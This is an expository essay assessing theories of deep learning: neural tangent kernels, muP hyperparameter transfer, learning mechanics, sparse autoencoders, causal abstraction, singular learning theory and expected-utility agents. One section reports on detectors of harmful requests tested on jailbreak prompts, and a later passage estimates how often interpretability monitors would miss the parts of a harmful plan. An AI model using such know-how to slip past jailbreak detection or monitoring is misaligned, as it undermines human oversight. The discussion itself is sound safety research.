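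Zhang and colleagues had already found a case that doesn't fit the theory. Preprocessing images of handwritten digits lowered a minimum-norm model's test error from 1.2% to 0.6% but raised its norm from about 220 to 390. Norms computed from different inputs may not be comparable, but then the theory should include a rule for when they are. Without one, a preference for simple functions is a plausible hypothesis, and nobody knows when it holds.

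### The neural tangent kernel

Another approach is to study very wide networks, which have so many units in each layer that their mathematics becomes easy. The main tool is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. It measures how much a correction on one training example changes the output for another input.

A network with just two weights shows how it works. Its output is f(x) = uvx, both weights start at 1, and the correct output for x = 1 is 1.5. The kernel for two inputs x and x′ multiplies the sensitivities of the two outputs to each weight and adds up the products:

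K(x, x′) = (vx)(vx′) + (ux)(ux′) = (u² + v²)xx′,

which is 2xx′ at the start. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an error of 0.5, the predicted change in the output for x = 3 is 0.1 × 0.5 × K(3, 1) = 0.3. In the real network each weight grows to 1.05, so the output for x = 3 rises from 3 to 3.3075. The prediction is slightly too low because the weights moved and the kernel grew with them, to 2.205xx′.

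In an infinitely wide network with the usual starting weights, each weight moves so little that the kernel stays constant, but there are so many weights that the output can still change a great deal. Training then amounts to linear regression, and theorists can calculate the final function exactly. According to Simon and colleagues, they can also predict its average test error accurately. The theory also reproduces double descent, in which test error first falls as models get larger, rises near the size at which they can just fit the training data, and then falls again.

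A network with a constant kernel doesn't learn features, the patterns in the data that hidden units come to respond to during training. Its hidden units respond to each input after training just as they did before. Because ordinary networks do learn features, the theory often greatly overestimates how many examples they need.

Researchers call training "lazy" when the weights and hidden responses barely change, and "rich" when they change substantially. Which one occurs depends on the scale of the network's output as well as its width. For example, multiplying the small network's output by a constant α gives f(x) = αuvx. If training has to raise the output for x = 1 by 1, both weights need to grow by only 1.7% when α is 30, but they have to more than triple when α is 0.1.

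Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues showed the same effect in 2019, in an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce. A network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the hidden units turned towards the three patterns the smaller network used. With a multiplier of 30, they hardly moved, although the error fell.

Theorists' claim that infinitely wide networks don't learn features depends on the usual scaling, in which the last layer's starting weights are proportional to 1/√width. If they are proportional to 1/width instead, the other weights have to change more during training, and infinitely wide networks do learn features.

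A researcher can test whether the kernel theory applies to a real network by comparing its hidden responses before and after training. Some recent evidence suggests that fine-tuning a language model, or training it a little more on a narrower task, is close to lazy, meaning that these responses barely change. The theory may therefore describe fine-tuning accurately even though it describes the original training badly.

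### Tuning a large model on a small one

Analysing infinitely wide networks has also produced a cheaper way to choose hyperparameters, the settings that training doesn't adjust, such as the learning rate. Engineers usually try many values, but the largest models cost too much to train repeatedly, and values that work on a small model often fail on a large one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found in *Tensor Programs V* that the best learning rate for a simple network changed roughly tenfold as its width grew from 256 to 8,192.

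They explain the cause with a network that has one layer of n hidden units and the output

f(x) = (v₁u₁ + … + vₙuₙ)x.

Under the standard scaling, each u starts at a size of about 1 and each v at about 1/√n. One training step with a learning rate of 1 adds θv to each u and θu to each v, where θ depends on the error. The new output contains θ(u₁² + … + uₙ²), which is about θn. The same step therefore changes the output by about 100θ in a network of width 100 and 10,000θ in one of width 10,000.

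The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, corrects this. Each v now starts at about 1/n, and the learning rate is 1/n for the v's and n for the u's. The main changes in the output become

(θ/n)(u₁² + … + uₙ²) + θn(v₁² + … + vₙ²) ≈ θ + θ = 2θ,

whatever the width. Simply dividing the standard learning rate by the width would also stop the output from blowing up, but it leads to the lazy limit, where the best settings don't carry over from one width to another.

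With μP, an engineer can tune a small model and copy the settings to a large one. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 13 million parameters and used its settings to train BERT-large, a language model with 350 million. The result beat the published one, and all the tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. They also copied settings from a 40-million-parameter model to the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They beat the published results again, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the training.

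This is strong evidence for the analysis behind μP, because the copied settings could easily have been wrong for the larger models. Some of the advantage over published results may come from other differences in training, but a more direct test also supported the analysis. Across networks of many widths, the learning rate that gave the lowest error stayed almost constant under μP but shifted under the standard scaling.

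Yang and colleagues were also clear about where the method stops working:

- The learning rate, the size of the starting weights and similar settings transfer. Settings for regularisation don't.
- Transfer may be insufficient when a model is fine-tuning on a small dataset, where overfitting is the main difficulty.
- The theory covers width. Transfer across depth, batch size and length of training rests on experiments with transformers, the design behind most language models.

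Simon and colleagues add that the theory doesn't fully explain why μP works so well in practice. It describes what happens as width goes to infinity, while real networks have widths far smaller than the number of training examples. For small models to be useful, the best settings have to stabilise quickly as width grows, and researchers have only begun to explain why they do. Depth is even harder to handle. Scaling each layer's contribution by either 1/depth or 1/√depth gives a stable limit, but transformers trained in the two ways reach qualitatively different solutions, and nobody yet knows which limit matters more.

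### The proposal for a learning mechanics

In April 2026 Simon and colleagues argued that results like these are the beginnings of a single theory, which they call learning mechanics. Unlike classical learning theory, it would predict what happens on average instead of giving guarantees for the worst case. It would describe the course of training using a few summary quantities, much as the gas laws use pressure and temperature. They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging, and also acknowledge gaps in each:

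| Line of evidence | Example | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that theorists can solve exactly | Networks without nonlinear units learn the strongest patterns in the data first | No general solution when the output is nonlinear in both weights and data |
| Informative limits | Lazy and rich training at infinite width | Competing limits for depth |
| Simple empirical laws | Test loss falls as a power of model size, data and computation | No reliable way to predict the powers in advance |
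| Hyperparameters that theorists can separate | μP | No full explanation at ordinary widths |
| Behaviour common to many systems | Different networks come to represent data in similar ways | The similarity depends on how researchers measure it |

One of the empirical laws shows how an idealised calculation can be right about a threshold and wrong about what happens beyond it. Suppose the loss near its minimum is ½sw², where w is a weight and s is the curvature. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηs. If η is 0.1 and s is 15, each step halves w and flips its sign. If s is 25, w grows in size by half at every step, and training should diverge. The threshold is s = 2/η, which is 20 here.

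Real networks have many weights, and the relevant curvature is in the direction where the loss curves most sharply. When each step uses the whole dataset, this curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, as the calculation suggests. But training doesn't diverge, and the curvature stays near 2/η, because the loss isn't exactly quadratic and the oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions. Theorists have since built more detailed models that closely predict the path of the weights. However, engineers usually train on small batches of examples, and the explanation for that case is still incomplete.

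### Seven requirements and a contrasting theory

Simon and colleagues say the finished theory should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. By "humble" they mean that it should state the conditions under which it breaks down, and that these should be taught along with it. They expect it to fail for many small or specially constructed networks.

A theory without such limits isn't necessarily stronger. *Understanding Deep Learning via Entropy Space Theory* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its framework as covering every possibility of any deep learning model. Its entropy space contains every way of dividing a set of possible inputs into groups. Any network that gives definite outputs divides its inputs this way, so the space covers it. But the space would cover a broken network equally well, so this coverage doesn't show which networks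 will generalise.

The mathematics also has a basic error. Li and colleagues try to prove that the space is a vector space, with addition defined as combining two sets. In a vector space, every element needs an inverse, which gives zero when added to it. Zero here is the empty set, but no set combined with {1, 2} gives the empty set. The proof shows instead that removing a set from itself leaves nothing, which isn't the required property. An error like this takes a few minutes to find, so it makes sense to check the theorems before spending time on the interpretation.

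### Does learning mechanics pass the other checks?

Learning mechanics does well on readiness. It has better instruments than most young sciences, since researchers can record every weight and output during training and repeat experiments cheaply. Many of the phenomena also appear in networks of very different kinds.

Sorting the claims is harder, because much of the paper consists of analogies with physics, which no experiment could contradict. The clearest general claim is the Discretization Hypothesis, that practical networks are approximations to infinitely large ones. On this view, making a network finite saves money but generally makes it perform worse. Simon and colleagues say that a general benefit from finite size would refute the hypothesis if nobody could get that benefit in another way. This is a better test than most frameworks have, but it would be hard to show that no other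 way exists, and Simon and colleagues admit that the hypothesis isn't yet precise.

The central terms also need clearer definitions. Theorists agree that feature learning requires at least a change in a network's hidden responses, but scrambling an untrained network's weights would also meet that condition. Researchers who look for recognisable concepts inside networks mean something much more specific by "feature", and Simon and colleagues list a formal definition among their open problems.

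Simon and colleagues also treat most other approaches to deep learning, including the information bottleneck, as complementary, on the grounds that researchers using them either seek a mechanics of learning or would benefit from one. This may be true, but it leaves the programme as a whole without a rival. Its individual results can still fail, and Simon and colleagues name ten open problems that they expect the theory can solve within a decade, so anyone can check in 2036 how many have been solved.

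*Quick Paper Review*, a critical post on LessWrong, says the paper argues better that there will be some theory than that the theory will be broad or useful, but finds neither argument convincing. Its main complaint is that learning mechanics has mostly explained findings that were already known and has had little practical use apart from methods like μP. The review argues that engineers could also have found μP by trial and error or from toy models, and some engineers told the reviewer that the academic theories hadn't helped them with language models. It adds that the paper's title promises too much, since learning mechanics doesn't aim to find the algorithm that any particular network has learned.

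The complaint about practical use is fair, and a funder should give it weight. The point about toy models is less damaging, because solvable toy models are the first of the five lines of evidence. If a simple toy model is enough to derive μP, that counts against the field's heavier mathematics but not against the approach.

Simon and colleagues had anticipated several other objections. One is that decades of work have produced no theory, to which they reply that deep learning's success is recent and that many more researchers can now test ideas on real systems. Supporters of vortex atoms also asked for more time, but they had no result comparable to μP. Simon and colleagues answer the objection that language models are far too complicated by arguing that theories of small parts can be useful before anyone has a theory of the whole. They also doubt that AI working alone will suddenly solve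 the problem, and think people will need a theory they can understand in order to oversee AI. The review finds this last answer the weakest, largely because it takes a more sceptical view of how useful present theory is.

### Could the answer lie in the data?

Some researchers think theorists are wrong to focus on training. A commenter on the review argued that sophisticated theory has had so little success with language models because the important structure is in the data. The reviewer replied that a rock can't generalise from any amount of data, so the learner matters as well.

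The experiment with random labels supports both. Generalisation disappeared when the researchers changed only the labels. When they kept the true labels and changed only the type of network, test accuracy fell from 86% to 52%, although both networks had about 1.7 million weights and fitted the training data perfectly. An adequate theory has to include the data, the network and how they interact. Simon and colleagues agree that the field needs a theory of data, but existing models of data are very simple. In one popular kind, the correct output depends only on the input's component along a single direction.

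*Thoughts on learning mechanics*, by a researcher in the area who likes the proposal, suggests judging whether theorists have found the right concepts by whether they can calculate the exponents in the scaling laws from first principles. Each exponent is a single number that depends on the data, the network and the training method together.

Suppose one theory predicts that loss on a new dataset falls as a power of model size with an exponent of 0.05, and another predicts an exponent of 0.1. If nothing else limits the loss, a model ten times as large should have about 11% less loss under the first theory and 21% less under the second, a difference that is routine to measure. The theorists would have to publish their numbers before anyone trains the models. They would also have to state the range of sizes over which they expect the law to hold, because a power law that fits small models may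 not fit larger ones.

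## Applying the checks to interpretability

Interpretability researchers can record and change every number inside a network, so they have far better access to their subject than neuroscientists have to the brain. Even so, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that people often describe the field as pre-paradigmatic. Two frameworks have organised much of its recent work. One describes what a network's parts are, and the other, causal abstraction, defines what it means for a network to carry out a particular algorithm. Simon and colleagues hope that interpretability will become the biology of deep learning while learning mechanics becomes its physics, but interpretability researchers still disagree about what a network's parts are.

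### Three features in two units

When a network processes a word, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, one per unit, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point. Many units respond to several unrelated things, although researchers once hoped that each would stand for one recognisable thing. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations rather than to a single unit. Moving the activations in that direction should make the network behave as if the concept were more strongly present. The superposition hypothesis adds that a layer stores many more concepts in this way than it has units.

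Two units are enough to store three features. Each feature is represented by an arrow of length 1, and the three arrows start at the same point, 120 degrees apart. The reading for a feature is how far the activation extends along its arrow. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative readings to zero gives the correct strengths. If the first two features are both present with strength 1, their arrows add up to an arrow halfway between them, and each feature reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are equally present, the arrows cancel out and all three readings are 0.

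The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together. Larger layers have much less interference, because two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.03. The example also shows why single units are hard to interpret. If the first arrow points straight up, the vertical unit outputs 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this mixing. It converts an activation h into a long list z of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation by adding up the corresponding arrows. The arrows form its dictionary, D. In the standard version, training minimises

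‖h − Dz‖² + λΣ|zᵢ|.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

If only the first feature is present in the three-arrow example, with λ = 0.1, estimating its strength as 1 gives a perfect reconstruction and a loss of 0.1. Estimating it as 0.95 lowers the loss to 0.0975. Standard autoencoders therefore underestimate the strengths of features. Newer designs avoid this, for example by keeping a fixed number of the largest strengths and dropping the penalty.

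Another problem is harder to fix. If the first two features often occur together, describing them separately gives a loss of 0.2. If the dictionary also contains a fourth arrow halfway between them, that arrow alone, at strength 1, rebuilds the activation exactly and gives a loss of only 0.1. Training therefore favors an entry for the pair, even if the network never uses the pair as a unit. The formula measures how efficiently a dictionary describes the activations, so inferring which features the network uses requires a bridging assumption.

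### What the view made possible

By mid-2024, researchers were applying sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters and finding millions of features. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these features were much easier to interpret than single units, and that strengthening or suppressing some of them changed the model's behaviour. Researchers also found directions without autoencoders, including one that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse a request. Several groups published dictionaries for open models so that others could study features without training an autoencoder.

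These are real achievements, but they are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem. Barez and colleagues point out that dictionaries can contain interpretable features even without superposition, and that units can respond to several things even when a layer has enough units for every feature. Neither finding therefore distinguishes superposition from its absence. The review treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis that has not been established.

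### Detecting harmful requests

Until 2025, most researchers judged autoencoders by how well they reconstructed activations and how interpretable their features looked. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team wanted a test they could describe without mentioning interpretability, and they reported its results in March 2025.

The task was to detect whether a user wanted something harmful. Some harmful prompts contained a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts looked harmful because they quoted a dangerous request and asked only for synonyms of its key words. The team trained detectors on 4,046 examples, then tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks absent from the training data.

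The main alternative was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, using weights learned from labelled examples. Smith and colleagues thought autoencoders might do better on the unfamiliar examples, because a detector that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training data. One that used about 20 features did well on new examples of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations also did worse on the unfamiliar examples, which suggests the autoencoder had discarded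 relevant information.

The autoencoder's features did help reveal formatting differences between the harmful and harmless datasets, such as prompts that ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probe too.

Smith and colleagues suggested that the model might have no single concept of harmful intent. In that case, there was none for the autoencoder to find, and the probe succeeded by mixing many concepts. They still took the result as evidence that autoencoders were the wrong tool for such jobs. They gave research on improving autoencoders a lower priority and guessed that the field had invested too much in them, but they did not call autoencoders useless.

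### Stronger baselines and known answers

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found much the same across many datasets, which is stronger evidence than a result from one task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, they compared autoencoder probes with simple ones under difficult conditions, including scarce data and wrong labels. The autoencoder probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simple methods did not consistently improve on the simple methods alone. Simple methods also did about as well at finding accidental patterns and low-quality data, two tasks where autoencoders had seemed to have an advantage.

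*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how an autoencoder would repeatedly give a promising result, only for the advantage to disappear when the researchers looked harder for a good baseline. They had wanted the autoencoders to outperform the baselines, which makes their conclusion more credible.

In these experiments, nobody knew which features the language model really used. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoided this problem by using artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. This can happen because an entry can reconstruct the data perfectly without corresponding to any one feature, as the entry for a pair of features did in the earlier example. Artificial data may differ from real activations in important ways, but the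 result means that good reconstruction is not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the right features.

### Features that are not single directions

Some networks store information in ways that no dictionary of single directions can capture. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes an example in small networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. Each symbol has its own direction, and its position in the sequence determines the order of magnitude of what it adds along that direction. With made-up numbers, an A in first position might add 1 along the A direction and an A in third position 0.01. If A occurs in both places, the activation extends 1.01 along that direction, and no separate direction represents "A in third position".

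This was a small recurrent network. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which an intermediate step of a computation had a nonlinear code, though they cited language model features that need more than one dimension. By November 2026, Barez and colleagues had found substantial evidence that not all representations are linear, and concluded that the linear view is a useful approximation in some settings. Nobody has yet given a general way to tell in advance which settings those are.

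Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one correct set of features. A larger dictionary often splits a feature into several narrower ones, and researchers have no principled way to choose between the two versions. Williams and colleagues compare this to biology, where cells, organs and organisms are all legitimate levels of study. They also point out that "feature" sometimes means a direction in the network and sometimes the thing that direction represents, such as a bridge in a photograph.

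This is a reasonable way to stop worrying about feature splitting. But if no dictionary is uniquely correct, researchers have to judge dictionaries by how useful they are, which makes the failures against simple probes more serious.

### The case for keeping autoencoders

The best defence of autoencoders is that they need no labels, so they can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for, whereas a linear probe can find only what its user already has labels for. Barez and colleagues say that autoencoders were designed for this kind of exploration, and that supervised methods are better for investigating a known concept. Smith and colleagues likewise expected autoencoders to remain useful for debugging mysterious behaviour.

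Smith and colleagues also warned that fundamental flaws are very hard to tell from ones that someone will fix. One newer design had already made substantial progress on feature absorption, where a general feature fails to appear because a more specific one has taken its place. But Barez and colleagues say that improvements in reconstruction and sparsity still don't reliably lead to better results on practical tasks.

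The defence is convincing for exploration, as long as people check what they find with another method. It doesn't support treating the dictionary as an inventory of the network's concepts.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

A list of features doesn't explain how a network uses them. Causal abstraction addresses this by comparing the network with an algorithm that a person can understand. The two match if corresponding changes to both have corresponding effects.

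Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about two pairs of digits. The correct answer is "yes" if the digits match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, does the same for the second pair, and then compares the two results.

In a simplified version of their network, the inputs are x₁ to x₄ and the first layer has four units. They compute x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃, with negative values replaced by zero. The network then answers "yes" if the first two units have the same total as the last two. The hypothesis is that the last two units store the result of checking the second pair. An interchange intervention tests this as follows:

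1. Run the network on a base input, 1 1 1 0. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no". The units output 0, 0, 1, 0.
2. Run it on a source input, 0 1 0 0. Only the second pair matches, so the answer is again "no". The units output 0, 1, 0, 0.
3. Make the corresponding change in the algorithm. Keep the base's result for the first pair (match) and use the source's result for the second (match). The algorithm now answers "yes".
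4. Return to the base run and replace the outputs of the last two units with those from the source run. The units now output 0, 0, 0, 0.
5. Let the network finish. The two totals are equal, so it answers "yes", as the algorithm did.

This is good evidence because neither input produces "yes" by itself. Researchers repeat the procedure for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's output matches the algorithm's, a score called interchange intervention accuracy.

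Trained networks rarely store a result in dedicated units. Researchers therefore look for a mapping from the activations to new coordinates, swap one or more of those coordinates, and then reverse the mapping. Distributed alignment search, the standard method, trains the mapping to maximize the score and usually allows only rotations. Geiger and colleagues had earlier used rotations to find the two-step algorithm in a network trained on a harder version of this task.

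### Any network, any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that solves the same task. The theorem needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as sentences do.
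- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- Every layer has some setting of its activations that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, if a layer's activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can compute what the algorithm would do with that input and select activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. Researchers then credit the network with computation that the mapping performs. Mutual information had a similar weakness, because it also doesn't measure how hard it is to extract the information in a layer.

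Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tested this in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. A powerful nonlinear mapping let them match the algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They also found good matches in small trained models that never learned the task. The largest model started to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training, but the match was nearly perfect at every stage.

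Using rotations on a version of the task with pairs, researchers had seemed able to find the two comparisons in the early layers but not in the third. With the powerful mappings, the match was almost perfect in every layer, so this difference between layers disappeared.

Philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had raised this problem before, arguing that under a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues accept the new theorem and still think causal abstraction is a suitable minimal definition of carrying out an algorithm, but they no longer expect every match to explain much. They think a good explanation should also predict what the network does with new inputs. For instance, if a child uses the two-step algorithm to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, the child should also succeed with arrows.

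This is a fair answer, but it means that most of the evidence comes from the later prediction rather than the match. The theorem guarantees a match on the inputs it covers, but not that researchers can learn the mapping from limited data. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested a mapping on names outside its training data, it scored low.

### Why a linear mapping isn't enough

Restricting the mapping to rotations or other linear functions makes the claim much stronger. In the experiments with language models, the scores of linear mappings followed the model's ability more closely. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that linear mappings can also create a connection that the network doesn't use.

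Suppose one direction, g, records whether a sentence is about a man (−1) or a woman (1), but has no effect on the verb. Another direction, n, controls the verb, which is plural if n is positive. Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so n is −1 for both. A researcher uses the coordinates a = g and b = n − g instead, so for the man, a is −1 and b is 0. If the researcher replaces the man's a with the woman's, which is 1, and converts back, n becomes a + b = 1, and the model continues "the man" with a plural verb. Gender appears to control grammatical number only because, in these coordinates, changing a while keeping b fixed also changes n.

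Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a link in a real language model, using only a rotation followed by a linear function of two coordinates. This case is harmless because nobody would believe that gender makes an English verb plural. Their second case is more troubling because the hypothesis is plausible. When adding 27 and 64, a model might store a signal to carry the one. If it does, removing the signal should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this signal in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the slightly more flexible mapping seemed to succeed.

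The researchers then deleted the two dimensions it had found. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Networks can compensate for missing parts, so the small drop isn't conclusive. But the researchers could also use the supposed carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which a genuine carry signal shouldn't do.

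Causal abstraction is therefore informative only with restrictions, each of which rules out a different way of getting a high score for the wrong reason. Researchers should choose these restrictions before they see the score. They should limit how complex the mapping can be, and run the same search on an untrained network to see how much the mapping can achieve by itself. They should also test the mapping on new kinds of input, and check that the network does worse without the part they claim to have found.

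### Stages of learning and the shape of beliefs

Two smaller frameworks start from existing mathematics instead of from patterns inside trained networks.

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, studies models in which many different weights compute the same function. One example is a network with input x, weights u and v, and output uvx, where the correct output is always zero. The network is correct whenever u = 0 or v = 0. Among all settings with both weights between −1 and 1, 5.6% have a squared error below 0.0001 at x = 1. If the error were instead u² + v², which is zero only when both weights are zero, the share would be 0.008%. The theory's learning coefficient measures how quickly this share shrinks as the error tolerance gets stricter. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution in this sense.

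For a Bayesian learner with n examples, the cost of a solution is roughly

nL + c log n,

where L is the average loss per example. Suppose a precise solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a crude one and a coefficient 10 higher. The learner should switch to the precise solution at about 9,100 examples. The theory therefore predicts that learning happens in stages, with sudden moves to more complex solutions.

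In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked an estimate of the coefficient while training small transformers and found that the networks did develop in stages, which supports the general prediction. But engineers train networks by gradient descent, not by Bayesian updating, and the theory did not predict what the networks would learn at each stage. The researchers worked that out by examining the networks afterwards.

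Adam Shai and colleagues made a more specific prediction the same year. Suppose a hidden machine repeatedly prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. If an observer who doesn't know where the cycle started sees a 1, the next digit is the random one with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If another 1 follows, the observer knows the next digit will be 0. Each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty that the machine is in a particular state. For some machines, the points an observer can reach form a fractal.

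Shai and colleagues calculated these points without looking at any network, then trained a transformer to predict the next symbol. A linear mapping of its activations reproduced the predicted fractal. They also tested a machine for which different beliefs can imply the same next symbol but different later ones. A network that predicts only one symbol ahead could have merged those beliefs, but the transformer kept them apart.

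This is the best example in interpretability of a result that the researchers didn't build in. They calculated a complicated shape in advance, and the activations could easily have failed to match it. It is less clear how widely the result holds, because the researchers knew the machine's hidden states, and nobody has a list of such states for English.

### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

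Disappointment with autoencoders widened a disagreement about the field's purpose. Ambitious researchers want to reverse-engineer networks completely, or nearly so, while pragmatic researchers want enough understanding to solve particular problems. Google DeepMind's team moved from the ambitious group to the pragmatic one and explained why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

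The team recommends choosing a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then finding a proxy task, a measurable task that researchers can attempt on today's models. Researchers should start with the simplest methods, such as asking the model or training a probe, and develop new ones only if those fail. The team also welcomes exploration driven by curiosity if it has a time limit and ends with a proxy task that tests what the researchers think they have learned.

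The strongest argument for this approach comes from autoencoders. Researchers improved reconstruction for years before they discovered that it was a poor measure of usefulness, and a proxy task could have shown this much earlier. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make a related proposal to judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible outside the field, though they don't want to discourage exploratory work.

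Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, also thinks partial understanding may be enough. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he suggested it would help to pick up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, provided other safety methods fill the gaps. Taken literally, those figures mean missing any given concept 19% of the time. If a harmful plan involved five concepts and the misses were independent, a monitor would miss all five only about 0.02% of the time.

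But the misses may well not be independent, which is the strongest argument on the ambitious side. DeepMind's autoencoder seemed to lose information about harmful intent systematically. If a method regularly misses one kind of thought, it could miss an entire dangerous plan made up of such thoughts. It is hard to know what a method misses without a nearly complete account of the network. Proxy tasks also use current models, and a method that works on them may fail on models that reason differently.

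Pragmatic researchers can also choose tasks that are too easy. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that pragmatism without discipline can become an excuse for vague claims. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical post, adds that researchers who measure both understanding and performance tend to end up prioritizing performance.

A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that nobody can foresee how the most important discoveries will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. This is a good reason not to require an application from every project. But a framework still needs tests of correctness, which don't depend on applications. Astronomers could compare Newton's theory with the motions of the planets long before anyone had a practical use for it. Likewise, the study with artificial data tested only whether autoencoders find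 the right features, so ambitious researchers have at least as much reason as pragmatic ones to take the result seriously.

Some researchers now change the networks instead of the methods for studying them. They train models in which most weights are zero, hoping that each remaining part will have a clearer role. This could make the new models easier to explain completely, but it helps explain existing models only if those models work in a similar way.

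Barez and colleagues describe the ambitious and pragmatic approaches as two of six orientations in the field. Others include studying how models develop during training and getting models to explain themselves. The review proposes common standards for evaluating claims about mechanisms, but it doesn't propose a single theory of what networks contain. This choice seems right for now, because researchers can agree on what counts as good evidence while they still disagree about what a feature is.

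### What to demand of the next framework

The record of these frameworks suggests five demands to make of the next one:

- **A definite claim.** "The network has this feature" can mean that the activations contain some information, that changing them alters the output, or that the network normally uses the information. The carry signal in *Parasite Features* met the first two conditions and apparently not the third. Authors should say which they mean.
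- **Tests with known answers.** Authors should apply their measure to a network with random weights, where it should find nothing learned, and to artificial data with known features, where it should find those features.
- **A result that nobody put in.** At least one prediction should come from the framework before anyone looks inside the network. It should also be as easy to get wrong as the fractal was.
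- **A serious rival.** The framework should compete with the best simple method, and its supporters should spend as much effort on improving that method as on their own. They should say beforehand which result would count against them.
- **A way to check a new network.** Someone who wants to use the framework on a new model needs a measurement that shows whether its assumptions hold there. For a dictionary of features, this could be how much the model's behaviour changes when reconstructions replace its activations, especially on unfamiliar inputs.

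The random-weights test is a sensible place to start because it usually needs no new data and only repeats an analysis the authors have already run.

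## Applying the checks to agent foundations

Agent foundations studies idealised objects, such as a reasoner with unlimited time or two minds that make exactly the same predictions. It has no equivalent of a trained network whose internal activity researchers can record. Experiments on today's AI systems couldn't refute most of its theorems, so a reviewer first has to decide what would count as success.

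An impossibility result can count, because it saves people from looking for something that doesn't exist. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give an example about reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. We might want such a reasoner to meet four requirements:

- A computer can approximate its beliefs.
- It isn't completely certain of anything that lacks a proof.
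- Its beliefs eventually become consistent, at least in a weak sense.
- It approaches certainty that all numbers have some property as it checks more and more of them without finding an exception.

In 2013 Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no reasoner can meet all four.

A definition can succeed by giving sensible results in cases its author didn't have in mind, as mutual information did in gambling. A theorem about agents is useful for AI only if real systems come close to meeting its premises. The most influential model of agents in AI safety relies on such a theorem.

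### The expected-utility maximiser

An expected-utility maximiser gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. If a gamble has a 30% chance of an outcome with utility 10 and otherwise gives an outcome with utility 0, its expected utility is 3, so the agent would prefer a guaranteed outcome with utility 4.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when this description fits an agent. They considered preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. The description fits if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy four axioms:

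- **Completeness.** For any lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X.
- **Transitivity.** If it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- **Independence.** If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X, and otherwise Z, to the same chance of Y, and otherwise Z.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

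An observer can then work out the utilities from the agent's choices, even if the agent doesn't calculate anything. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. If we set the utility of A to 1 and C to 0, and the agent is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then B has a utility of 0.7.

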